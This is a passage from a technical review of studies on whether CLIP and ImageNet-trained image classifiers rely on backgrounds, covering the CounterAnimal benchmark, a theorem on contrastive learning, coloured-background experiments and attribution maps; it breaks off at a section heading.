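Whether CLIP or ImageNet-trained models drop more depends on the model used to choose the photos. On the original photographs, the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 drops twice as much as the ImageNet-trained one (20.00 points against 9.99). On CounterAnimal-I it drops slightly less (16.53 against 18.42). The same reversal occurs for ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/32. Among the CLIP models, only the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M still drops more on CounterAnimal-I than the ImageNet-trained model with the same encoder design.

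When photographs are chosen by an ImageNet model's errors instead of a CLIP model's, the average drop for ImageNet-trained models rises from 14.0 points to 21.9, while the average for CLIP models falls only from 17.1 to 15.7. The photographs are still nearly as hard for CLIP, so some of the difficulty of the hard groups must be common to both kinds of model, whether it comes from a shared shortcut or just from animals that are difficult to see.

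Effective robustness gives the same ranking. A line fitted to the ImageNet-trained models on CounterAnimal-I, leaving out the selecting ResNet-50, is

logit(β) = 1.08 × logit(x) − 1.19

where x is the easy accuracy and β the predicted hard accuracy. All 28 CLIP models lie above this line, by 7 points on average, whereas on the original photographs they average about 2.5 points below the corresponding line. The ResNet-50 lies almost 6 points below the line for the other ImageNet-trained models. Its drop is also the largest of all 43 models, slightly above that of AlexNet, which is much less accurate.

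Averaging results from the two versions would not show that CLIP is more robust overall. The 15 ImageNet-trained models all learned from the same photographs, while the CLIP models learned from several different collections. The ResNet-50 may therefore resemble the other ImageNet-trained models more closely than the LAION-400M ViT-B/32 resembles the other CLIP models, which would make CounterAnimal-I harder for the ImageNet-trained models.

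### The backgrounds that each model selected

Wang and colleagues list the backgrounds in both versions for nine animals and conclude that different models capture very different spurious features, but their list only partly supports this.

| Animal | Easy background | Hard in the original | Hard in CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | ground | water | rock |
| Brambling | grass | sky | water |
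| Bulbul | sky | tree | grass |
| Vulture | sky | tree | tree |
| Box turtle | grass | earth | water |
| Common iguana | earth | shrub | shrub |
| Whiptail | earth in the original, water in CounterAnimal-I | human | shrub |
| Agama | rock | tree | grass |
| Crocodile | earth | grass | tree |

The CLIP model and the ResNet-50 have the same easy background for eight of the nine animals, so they mostly share the same shortcuts, if a shortcut means that a familiar background helps the model. The hard background differs for seven animals, or six if the bulbul's original pair was sky and grass, as in the paper's full list of the dataset. Two models can easily differ on which of several difficult backgrounds is worst, even if both have trouble with all of them.

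### Two explanations for the reversal

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data. LAION and ImageNet contain different correlations, so CLIP and ImageNet models learn different shortcuts, and a test built from one model's errors reveals the shortcuts learned by that kind of model. If this is right, CounterAnimal-I supports their case for testing CLIP on photographs chosen with CLIP.

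But a reversal could also occur if neither kind of model had shortcuts of its own. Choosing photographs by a model's errors inflates that model's drop, and also inflates other models' drops to the extent that they make the same errors. ImageNet-A is an extreme case because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

As an illustration, suppose there are 100 photographs of an animal on each of five backgrounds, and a model's true accuracy is 60% on all of them. Its measured accuracy will still vary between backgrounds, with a standard deviation of

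√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The expected gap between the highest and lowest of five such values is 2.33 standard deviations, or about 11 points. CounterAnimal's 5-point rule would therefore keep this animal more than 90% of the time, even though the background has no effect here. With 400 photographs per background instead of 100, the expected gap would halve.

Other models tested on the same photographs inherit part of this gap. If a second model has the same accuracy, its expected drop is

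expected drop of second model = ρ × drop of selecting model

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers on individual photographs.

| Model | Expected drop, same photographs | Expected drop, new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting model | 11.4 | 0 |
| Similar model, ρ = 0.5 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Less similar model, ρ = 0.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Unrelated model, ρ = 0 | 0 | 0 |

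A table like this could seem to show that one family of models relies on backgrounds more than another, even though the difference is due only to which photographs happened to end up in each group.

However, luck is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. The drops of the 14 ImageNet-trained models other than the ResNet-50 are on average 7.6 points larger on CounterAnimal-I than on the original photographs. Luck of the size in the illustration could produce this only if these models' errors correlated much more strongly with the ResNet-50's than with the CLIP model's, with a difference in ρ of about 0.67. The groups in the original dataset also average more than 100 photographs, and luck has less influence on which backgrounds have the highest and lowest accuracy when they truly differ in difficulty.

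Selecting photos with one model can also favour that model's lasting peculiarities, which would reappear on new photos. The LAION-400M ViT-B/32's drop shrinks by 10.5 points from the original to CounterAnimal-I, while the other CLIP models' drops shrink by 1.1 on average. For the three other ViT-B/32 models with the same input image size, the drop shrinks by 3 to 5 points. For the ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, it shrinks by only about half a point, so sharing an encoder design with the selecting model seems to matter more here than sharing its training data. A CLIP ConvNeXt-B trained on LAION-400M is an exception, as its drop shrinks by about 10 points, but it is also one of the least accurate models in the test.

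Even when a whole family of models shares a weakness, the cause may not be a background shortcut. For example, ImageNet-trained models might have more trouble with animals partly hidden by plants. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that reliance on backgrounds cannot be the only reason for the original CounterAnimal gaps.

### Separating the explanations

Researchers could measure the effect of luck by testing the models on new photographs. They could keep CounterAnimal's 45 animals and pairs of backgrounds, collect more recent pictures from iNaturalist, and retest all the models. Or they could choose the backgrounds using half of the photographs and measure the drops on the other half. If the selecting model's drop shrank towards those of similar models, luck had inflated it. If CLIP models still dropped more on the original pairs and ImageNet-trained models still dropped more on the pairs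 from CounterAnimal-I, the reversal would need an explanation other than luck.

A selecting model's lasting peculiarities would still affect a test set with new photographs, because the model's errors would have determined the pairs of backgrounds. To remove this influence, researchers need several selecting models of each kind, and they should test each model only on groups that other models chose. The selecting models for the two existing versions also differ in both training and architecture, since one is a CLIP vision transformer and the other an ImageNet-trained convolutional network. Using OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 and the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 instead would largely remove the difference in architecture. If photographs chosen by the CLIP ResNet-50 were also especially hard for CLIP vision transformers, but not for ImageNet-trained vision transformers of similar accuracy, the training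 would be the likely cause.

Choosing backgrounds by how often each animal appears on them in the training images would avoid choosing them by a model's errors. Suppose an animal appears mostly on snow in LAION and mostly on grass in ImageNet. If each kind of model has learned shortcuts from its own training data, CLIP should do better on snow and ImageNet-trained models should do better on grass. Poor visibility in grass would lower the accuracy of both kinds of model there, so it alone would be unlikely to produce this opposite pattern.

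## Theory and controlled training experiments

Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of the training method, because CLIP and ImageNet-trained models also learn from different pictures. Wang and colleagues therefore proved a theorem about a simplified version of CLIP and trained models on pictures whose backgrounds they had coloured themselves. They conclude that CLIP's training protects against shortcuts no better than supervised training, which uses labelled examples.

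### A model with one animal feature and one background feature

The simplified version comes from Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), who had used it in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* to argue the opposite. It reduces every picture to two numbers, one for a feature that defines the animal and one for the background. There are two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1. These could be polar bear and brown bear, with snow (b = +1) and grass (b = −1) as the backgrounds. The two numbers are

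animal feature = y + random variation with standard deviation σ

background feature = μb + random variation with standard deviation s

The background matches the label (b = y) with probability p. In the training data p is above one half, and in the test data it is one half, so the background no longer helps predict the label. μ sets the strength of the background relative to the animal, whose average strength is 1. Captions come from the same two numbers, so they fully describe both the animal and its background.

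Both encoders are linear, which means that they only multiply their input by adjustable weights. The loss is simpler than CLIP's too. It has no temperature and no logarithm, and it measures similarity by the dot product instead of the cosine:

loss = average over i ≠ j of ½ [sim(i, j) − sim(i, i) + sim(j, i) − sim(i, i)] + penalty on large weights

Here sim(i, j) is the similarity between image i and caption j.

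With this loss one can work out what the trained encoders will do. The similarity between a picture and a text becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the picture and one from the text, and each pair counts in proportion to how strongly the two features vary together in the training data. The text for a candidate label contains the animal's average value and a zero for the background. The score for "polar bear" is then, apart from a constant factor,

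score = (1 + σ²) × animal feature + μ(2p − 1) × background feature

and the score for "brown bear" is the same with the opposite sign. The model answers "polar bear" if the first score is positive. The factor μ(2p − 1) corresponds to the 2 for snow in the text vector of the earlier toy example.

### Theorem 1 and a worked example

Theorem 1 gives limits on the model's errors under four conditions:

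- The background is strong: μ ≥ (σ² + 2)/2.
- The background almost always matches the label in training: p = 1 − o(1), where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as the number of training pairs grows.
- The animal varies more from picture to picture than the background does, so σ is larger than s, and σ doesn't shrink as the data grow.
- The inputs have at least roughly as many dimensions as there are training pairs, which makes the model overparameterised (large enough to memorise its training data).

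With high probability, the trained model then satisfies

error when the background misleads ≥ 1 − Φ(κ₁) − o(1)

accuracy when the background agrees ≥ 1 − Φ(κ₂) − o(1)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and

κ₁ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / D

κ₂ = (−2μp − σ²) / D

D = √[(1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s²]

The model does well when the background suggests the right label and performs at or below chance when it suggests the wrong one.

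For example, suppose the animal feature has variance 1 and the background has μ = 2 and s = 0.5, with p close to 1. The first condition holds because 2 > (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Then D = √(4 + 9 × 0.25) = 2.5, so κ₁ = (1 + 2 − 4)/2.5 = −0.4 and κ₂ = (−4 − 1)/2.5 = −2. By the theorem, the error is at least about 66% on polar bears on grass, and the accuracy is at least about 98% on polar bears on snow.

The score formula gives the model's actual accuracy. Both features have a weight of 2 in this example, so a polar bear on grass scores 2 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −2 on average, with a standard deviation of √(2² × 1 + 2² × 0.25) = 2.24. The model gets 81% of these pictures wrong and 99.6% of the polar bears on snow right. The theorem's limits are looser because the proof uses 2μp − 1 as the background's weight, where the model's definition gives μ(2p − 1), and takes the misleading background's average as −1 instead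 of −μ. These look like slips, but they don't invalidate the theorem, since its limits still hold for every μ that meets the first condition when p is close to 1.

### What the theorem leaves open

How much the background misleads the model depends on both μ and p. The table gives the accuracy on pictures with a misleading background, using the same σ and s as in the example.

| Background matches label in training | μ = 1 | μ = 1.5 | μ = 2 |
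|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 75% | 77% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 72% | 54% | 29% |
| almost 100% | 69% | 45% | 19% |

Nobody knows where LAION belongs in this table. Among the pictures that Wang and colleagues found in LAION, about three showed an animal on its easy background for every one that showed it on the hard background. If that ratio were typical, the row for 75% would be a better guide than the last row, and the theorem would not apply. The strength μ is even harder to estimate, since counting pictures can't measure it. Wang and colleagues describe a strong background as one that takes up much of the picture. That description fits many web pictures but fits the CounterAnimal photographs less well, because the team removed those in which the animal looked small.

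The theorem also does not cover supervised models, so it cannot support the claim that CLIP's training method has no advantage over supervised training. In the worked example, supervised training could well do worse. If the background always matched the label, the linear classifier with the fewest errors on such data would weight the background eight times as heavily as the animal (μ/s² = 8 against 1/σ² = 1), because the background varies so little. It would misclassify more than 99.9% of the misleading pictures, compared with 81% for the simplified CLIP. A classifier trained on a finite number of pictures would not reach exactly these weights, but training would push it in the same direction. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for ordinary supervised training that relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on new data of the same kind.

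### A similar theory that favours CLIP

Xue and colleagues fixed the strength of the background at μ = 1, the same as the animal's. The background's weight therefore cannot exceed 1, while the animal's weight is 1 + σ², so the animal's weight is always larger. With σ = 1 and a nearly constant background, their version of CLIP correctly classifies 69% of misleading pictures and 81% of all test pictures. No model could exceed 85% on this test, because the animal feature itself is sometimes ambiguous.

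*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in supervised training, an overparameterised classifier tends towards solutions that memorise few examples. If it relies on the background, it has to memorise only the rare exceptions, such as polar bears on grass. It therefore gets at most a third of the pictures with misleading backgrounds right.

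This result also holds only under strict conditions. At most one training example in 2,001 can be an exception, and there must be at least 100 exceptions, so the training set needs about 200,000 examples. At that size, the background's standard deviation s can be at most about 0.06. Real snow and grass probably vary more than that, and the background in the worked example does too, with an s of 0.5.

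The two theories don't contradict each other. They reach different results for CLIP because they use different values of μ in the same score formula, and the first condition of Theorem 1 excludes μ = 1. Wang and colleagues show that CLIP can do worse than chance, and Xue and colleagues show that it can do better than supervised training, but the same model could do both.

Xue and colleagues also argue that CLIP can learn about an object from captions of pictures in other classes. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this argument, which requires many classes. If all pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves, a supervised classifier can't separate trees from greenness. But pictures of wolves or ski resorts may have bare trees in the background, and if the captions mention them, CLIP can learn that trees need not be green. A supervised classifier is trained only with the label "wolf" for a wolf picture,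 so it doesn't learn this from the bare tree.

In the mathematical version, each class has a defining feature and a spurious feature that is α times as strong. Both also appear in other classes, where they are unrelated to each other and β times as strong as usual. For α = 10 and β = 1/3, supervised training gets at most 60% of test pictures right, while CLIP gets all of them right if there are enough classes, about 3,600. CLIP can therefore classify an animal correctly against a background ten times as strong, if other classes show the two features separately. If captions mentioned these weaker features only a tenth of the time, CLIP would need about ten times as many classes. The web may well cover enough subjects, but few captions describe everything in a picture.

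### How much the captions describe

The two-feature model gives the animal a weight of 1 + σ² on the assumption that each caption describes how that particular animal looks. If captions only name the animal, the weight falls to 1, and CLIP's accuracy on misleading pictures falls from 69% to 50% in the version by Xue and colleagues and from 19% to 2% in the worked example for Theorem 1. Theorem 1's assumption about captions favors CLIP, because a web caption such as "polar bear print" doesn't describe the individual bear.

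Describing the background in the training captions, however, makes no difference in this model. The text for a candidate label has a zero for the background, so whatever the captions recorded there drops out of the score. *SAGE* (2025), which studies spurious features in CLIP, instead traces the problem to captions that leave the background out. If most pictures captioned "a photo of a landbird" show land, CLIP can treat the land as an unstated part of the caption. This suggests that naming the background might help, which one can test by training on captions with and without the background named.

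### ColoredCOCO

Wang and colleagues used ColoredCOCO, which places objects from nine classes of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, on plain coloured backgrounds. In training, each class appears on its own colour 80% of the time and on ten other randomly chosen colours the rest of the time. For example, airplanes might usually appear on brown and birds on cyan. In the shifted test, the classes swap colours, so an airplane can appear on cyan.

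They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models on these pictures using CLIP's own loss. One set of captions named only the object ("a photo of airplane"), and the other also named the background colour. For comparison, they added a new classifier to the same image encoders and fine-tuned the encoders and classifier on the labels. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Image encoder | Training on ColoredCOCO | Usual colours | Swapped colours |
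|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 69.67 | 68.33 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP, object captions | 95.67 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP, object and colour captions | 94.11 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 94.44 | 5.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 73.11 | 71.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, object captions | 97.89 | 21.00 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, object and colour captions | 97.11 | 1.67 |
| ViT-B/16 | supervised | 94.78 | 1.33 |

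Random guessing would score 11%, and a model that used only colour would score 0%. Most of the fine-tuned models score close to 0%, so they must be predicting the class that usually has the colour in the image. CLIP's loss doesn't prevent a model from learning this shortcut. Naming the colour in the captions didn't help either. Both models scored lower with the longer captions, which fits the linear model better than the explanation in *SAGE*.

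The ViT-B/16 trained with object captions is an exception, keeping 21% accuracy on swapped colours against 1.33% for supervised training. All the percentages are consistent with a test set of 900 pictures, which would mean 189 correct answers against 12, a difference far too large to come from the choice of test pictures. This result contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that neither kind of caption gives any non-trivial robustness over supervised training, though the statement is true of the ResNet-50, where supervised training did slightly better.

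The cause could be the loss or just the training settings. Wang and colleagues tried several learning rates and other settings and kept the model with the highest accuracy on the usual colours, which favours models that have learned the colours well. If the best ViT-B/16 came from a low learning rate, it might have kept more of what it knew before fine-tuning. They report a single score for each condition, so it is unclear whether the 21% would recur in a second run.

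Before fine-tuning, the two models lost only 1.34 and 1.89 points when the colours changed, as expected, since nothing on the web ties airplanes to brown backgrounds in particular. The large drops therefore come from fine-tuning on the biased pictures. All the models in the table, including the supervised ones, started from CLIP's pretrained image encoders. So ColoredCOCO compares two ways of fine-tuning CLIP, and does not show whether pretraining on captions or on ImageNet's labels creates more reliance on backgrounds.

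### Coloured digits with perfect captions

CLIP's text encoder might have represented the ColoredCOCO captions poorly. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues made MultiColoredMNIST from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and replaced the captions with error-free codes for the digit and colour. They varied the number of classes from 2 to 10, how reliably the digit indicates the correct label, and how reliably the colour indicates it for the digits 0 and 1. The table gives the percentage accuracy on 0 and 1 when the usual link between colour and label is reversed.

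| Digit matches label | Colour matches label | CLIP-style, 2 classes | Supervised, 2 classes | CLIP-style, 10 classes | Supervised, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 81.9 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| 90% | 90% | 50.1 | 50.1 | 48.0 | 52.1 |
| 75% | 75% | 43.2 | 43.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| 75% | 90% | 16.4 | 17.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Across all 24 combinations in the experiment, the two methods' accuracies on reversed colours differ by only 1.2 points on average and 4.1 at most. Both methods mostly rely on whichever clue is more reliable, the digit or the colour.

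However, the design makes similar scores likely. Wang and colleagues used perfect codes as captions and rewrote CLIP's loss as two classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour, so their CLIP-style model is a supervised classifier with a second output for colour. It never has to match a picture to its own caption among others of the same digit, and the captions don't describe how a digit is written. Xue and colleagues attribute much of CLIP's advantage to this kind of matching and to captions with this kind of detail. Their theory predicts little or no advantage here, so the result isn't evidence against it.

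Xue and colleagues ran their own experiment with coloured digits, in which models had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits were on shades of blue and 99.5% of the high ones were on shades of red. The captions were again artificial codes, but they could specify the exact digit and the exact shade. When captions usually gave the exact digit, a model trained with CLIP's loss was more accurate than a supervised one in tests with random colours. Its accuracy fell when the captions gave only the group of digits, and specifying the exact shade hardly mattered.

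The comparison is confounded because the detailed captions identified the digit in each image, while the supervised model was trained only on the labels "low" and "high". A supervised model trained on all ten digit labels might have gained just as much. The advantage may therefore come from the extra information in the captions rather than from the loss function. That would still be relevant to web data, where captions can hold more detail than a class label.

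For real photographs, Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of fixed, pretrained encoders, using COCO and Conceptual Captions (a collection of captioned web images). Training with CLIP's loss gave higher effective robustness on variants of ImageNet than supervised training did, and replacing the captions with plain labels reduced it. But CLIP's loss also gave lower accuracy on ordinary test images, so accuracy on the variants was about the same for both methods. None of these tests isolates the effect of the background.

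### From synthetic data to the web

The experiments with coloured backgrounds are good evidence that training with CLIP's loss can produce a severe shortcut, but they can't show how severe the shortcuts from web data are, because small changes to a coloured dataset have large effects. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, trained supervised networks on digits that had their usual colour 80% of the time. Accuracy on swapped colours was 38.72% when the remaining 20% had colours that no digit usually had, and 97.56% when they had the usual colours of other digits.

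ColoredCOCO follows this design and seems to use the harder version, in which no training image shows one class on another's usual colour. Web data is less extreme, since LAION contains polar bears on grass and many other animals on snow. Even a few such pictures may teach a model that the animal and the background can be separated. Captions written from one template also lack the variety of real captions, which could help CLIP, but real captions are often irrelevant or incomplete, which could hurt it.

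Larger experiments with partly controlled data come closer to real pretraining. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on captioned ImageNet pictures plus pictures in other styles, such as sketches and clipart. Training on more styles helped. But models that had seen a style with only some classes were worse at recognising the other classes in that style than models that had never seen the style. Perhaps they had learned to associate the style with the classes they saw in it. Snow could have a similar effect if only a few kinds of animal appear on it in the training data.

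*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) took a large training set, removed the pictures that resembled the usual test sets more closely than ImageNet's pictures do, and trained CLIP again. The retrained models kept most of their accuracy, so near-copies of the test pictures don't explain CLIP's robustness on those tests.

The same approach could test the explanation behind CounterAnimal. Researchers could train two CLIP models on equally large subsets of LAION, one with the usual mix of backgrounds and the other with snow and grass equally common behind polar bears, and compare the models' accuracy drops. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) gives an idea of the computing time needed. Training about 28 ViT-B/32 CLIP models on subsets of the LAION-200M dataset took some 8,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about 290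 hours per model.

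## Attribution maps, edited images and masked backgrounds

A CLIP model can misclassify a hard CounterAnimal photograph because of the background, or because the animal is flying, half hidden or far away. Accuracy alone cannot separate these causes, so Agarwal and colleagues traced wrong answers to regions of the picture, and Rubinstein and colleagues removed the background and classified what was left. Both groups conclude that backgrounds explain less of the accuracy drop than Wang and colleagues suggest, but their results imply background effects of very different sizes.

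### How the attribution method works

Agarwal and colleagues released their method, cluster-based concept importance (CCI), in November 2025 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. It needs no extra training and has five steps:

1. The image encoder splits the picture into patches (14 × 14 for a ViT-B/16) and computes a vector for each. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the patches into seven clusters with similar vectors. One cluster might contain the bear's fur and another the snow.
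2. The encoder also has one vector for the whole picture, which gathers information from the patches through a mechanism called attention. CCI hides one cluster at a time by setting the attention paid to its patches to zero.
3. With cluster k hidden, CCI again measures how similar the picture is to the label that the model predicted. If the similarity falls from s to sₖ, the importance of the cluster is wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ), its share of the falls for all clusters.
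4. GroundedSAM, a program that outlines objects named in a text prompt, separates the foreground from the background. A wrong answer is background-driven if the important regions overlap mainly with the background, and foreground-driven otherwise.
5. For each foreground-driven error, the language model GPT-4o judges from the two class names whether the predicted and the true class look alike.

As an invented example, suppose that a model labels a polar bear on grass "brown bear", and that the picture has only two clusters.

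| Similarity to | Whole picture | Grass hidden | Bear hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown bear" (predicted) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| "polar bear" (correct) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

Hiding the grass lowers the score for "brown bear" by 0.02, and hiding the bear lowers it by 0.06. The bear therefore gets 75% of the importance, so the error comes mainly from the foreground.

To check that the maps find regions the model uses, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the most important pixels of ImageNet photographs with noise, half a percent at a time, and measured how fast accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.18 with CCI's ranking of the pixels and 0.25 with the next-best method's.

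It is unclear which layers the method masks. The paper describes hiding the cluster in every layer of the encoder, but the supplement by Agarwal and colleagues mentions only the last transformer block. By that block, the patches that show the bear already contain information from the patches around them, so hiding the grass only there would remove just part of its influence.

### Background-driven errors on CounterAnimal

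Agarwal and colleagues applied CCI to the errors of a CLIP ViT-B/16. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

| | Easy group | Hard group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified photographs | 32.1% | 46.6% | 14.5 points |
| Background-driven, as a share of errors | 6.23% | 7.26% | |
| Background-driven, as a share of all photographs | 2.0% | 3.4% | 1.4 points |

By this count, background-driven errors make up only about a tenth of the gap between the groups. This assumes that 6.23% and 7.26% are shares of the errors, not of all photographs. In the workshop version, Agarwal and colleagues describe them as fractions of errors. The corresponding figure for confusions between similar classes, 60.4%, is also higher than the total error rate of either group, so it cannot be a share of all photographs. Even if the background figures were shares of all photographs, they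 would account for 1.0 of the 14.5 points.

Most of the errors confuse similar animals. For example, the model labelled a bittern as an American egret, and the map shows that the model relied on the bird itself. In another case, it relied on the background and labelled a bullfrog as a water snake. The workshop version defines the 60.4% as a share of the foreground-driven errors only, which would make it about 56% of all errors.

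### Errors that the maps can miss

A background can cause an error without dominating the map. In the invented example, the bear has three quarters of the importance, yet hiding the grass lowers the score for "brown bear" to 0.28 while the score for "polar bear" stays at 0.29, so the model answers correctly. The error is both a confusion between similar animals and a result of the background, but CCI counts it only as a confusion between animals. Such cases could be common on CounterAnimal, because the right name is usually among CLIP's top five and a small change in the scores can alter which name comes first.

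The maps also miss errors caused by the absence of a helpful background. In the toy example at the start, the grass added nothing to either score, and the model was wrong only because there was no snow. A map for "brown bear" would therefore put all the importance on the animal.

This second problem especially affects the comparison between the groups. If snow helps CLIP to name polar bears, it turns errors in the easy group into correct answers, but Agarwal and colleagues counted background-driven cases only among the errors. They show one such correct answer, a water ouzel that CLIP recognised mainly by the water around it. A count of these answers in the easy group would be better evidence about the gap than a count of errors.

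Waterbirds can be used to check the maps because accuracy on it shows the effect of the background. Most of the errors made by the CLIP ViT-B/16 that Balasubramanian and colleagues tested disappeared when the background changed. Yet Agarwal and colleagues found that, in misclassified Waterbirds pictures, an average of only 0.16 of CCI's attention fell on the background, compared with 0.04 for TextSpan, an older method. They take the higher figure as a sign that CCI is better at detecting reliance on backgrounds, which is plausible, but even 0.16 is low if the background was decisive for most of the errors.

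Another source of undercounting is the prompt for GroundedSAM, which asks for the class name and "foreground objects". Agarwal and colleagues added these words so that a distracting object, such as a bucket beside a polar bear, would not count as background. But in CounterAnimal, the whiptail's hard background is a person holding it, and the mask may well include the hand. An error caused by the hand would then count as foreground-driven. GroundedSAM's masks are accurate. On 12,419 ImageNet pictures that already had masks, the overlap between the two sets averaged 0.93 out of 1.

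A small change to the method would address the first two problems. It could measure how hiding a cluster changes the predicted label's score minus the correct label's score, instead of the predicted label's score alone. In the invented example, hiding the grass moves this difference from +0.01 to −0.01, so the grass is decisive. Measuring the effect of missing snow would require adding snow to the picture.

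### COVAR: the same objects on 20 backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues also made COVAR (controlled variants), a test set in which the background changes but the object is meant to stay the same. It starts from 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 33 classes, 19 of them animals. An image-editing model, Emu2, placed each object on 20 backgrounds, including a railway track, a desert, the open sea and a living room, which produced 33,000 pictures. Eleven further changes to each picture, such as a smaller object, a new viewpoint, a flip or a rotation, bring the total to 396,000.

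A CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the 33,000 pictures with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. The drop exceeded 50 points for the alligator lizard, the slug and the water ouzel, but there was little or none for the chimpanzee, the sea anemone and the warplane. It also varied between models. For the barn spider, it was about 80% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 20% for the ViT-B/16.

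The wrong answers often match the new background. Averaged over all the objects placed on a railway track, the top predictions were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". In the sky they were "vulture" and "airship", and on a rocky shore "water ouzel" and "hermit crab". Every class appears equally often on every background, so these differences must come from the scenery. Some of them also match CounterAnimal, where the vulture is easiest to recognize in the sky and the water ouzel on water.

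Background-driven errors rose to 15.6% of all errors on the new backgrounds, from 6.7% on CounterAnimal and 9.1% on ImageNet. COVAR can therefore serve as a second check on the maps. The model was right on about 76% of the original photographs and 52.2% of the edited ones. Background-driven errors then made up roughly 2.2% of the originals (9.1% of 24%) and 7.5% of the edited pictures (15.6% of 47.8%). That increase of 5.3 points is less than a quarter of the 23.78-point drop, although the background was the only thing that Emu2 had instructions to change. (The estimate is rough, because the 9.1% is for all of ImageNet and not just these 33 classes.)

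Either the editing also damaged the objects, or the maps miss most of the errors that a new background causes. If the maps missed the same proportion on CounterAnimal, the background would account for about 6 of the 14.5 points instead of 1.4. This is only a guess, because edited pictures differ so much from wildlife photographs.

### Scale and viewpoint

The table gives COVAR results for 10 of the 18 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested, first with new backgrounds only and then with the object also made smaller. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are CLIP-like models that score each image–caption pair separately during training.

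| Model | Accuracy, new background | Background-driven share of errors | Accuracy, smaller object | Background-driven share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
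| ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 at 256 pixels | 57.5% | 16.5% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 at 384 pixels | 64.1% | 19.8% | 37.8% | 36.8% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 at 256 pixels | 54.8% | 36.0% | 25.6% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-SO/14 at 224 pixels | 63.3% | 25.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |

In all of these models, making the object smaller cuts accuracy by 26 to 32 points and raises the background's share of the errors. In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant beside a railway track but labelled it "freight car" when it was smaller. A new viewpoint lowers accuracy about as much, to 26.1% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, but hardly changes the background's share (16.8%). Horizontal flips make almost no difference, and cropping, which makes the object larger, helps slightly.

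These results make differences in size and pose between CounterAnimal's groups a more serious concern. For example, the flying flamingos in the hard group are probably also smaller in the frame than the standing ones. But COVAR's changes are probably much larger than any in CounterAnimal, whose team removed photographs in which the animal did not fill most of the picture. COVAR enlarges the scene around the object by a factor of up to 8. If that factor refers to width, an object that filled a 224-pixel picture would shrink to 28 pixels, less than the width of two ViT-B/16 patches. An object that small may not form its own cluster, which would shift the maps towards the background whatever the model relied on.

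In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) varied object size and background separately. They cut each object out of its ImageNet photograph along its bounding box, filled the hole with generated background, and pasted the object back at three sizes, either on its own background or on one from another picture. The table gives accuracy for objects in the centre of a 224-pixel picture. The CLIP-pretrained model had been fine-tuned on ImageNet before it was tested.

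| Object size in pixels | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background | CLIP-pretrained ViT-B, own background | CLIP-pretrained ViT-B, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 65.9% | 46.6% | 71.3% | 46.4% |
| 84 × 84 | 56.5% | 28.4% | 63.7% | 28.6% |
| 56 × 56 | 38.6% | 8.7% | 44.8% | 7.2% |

The drop in accuracy from a random background grows as the object shrinks, from 19 to 30 points for the ResNet-50 and from 25 to 38 for the CLIP-pretrained model. Both models thus rely more on the background when the object is small, which supports the suspicion that CounterAnimal, with its large animals, understates the effect of backgrounds on ordinary snapshots. The CLIP-pretrained model loses more accuracy at every size, but it has a different architecture and starts from a higher accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of CLIP's training.

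### SigLIP 2, larger models and filtered data

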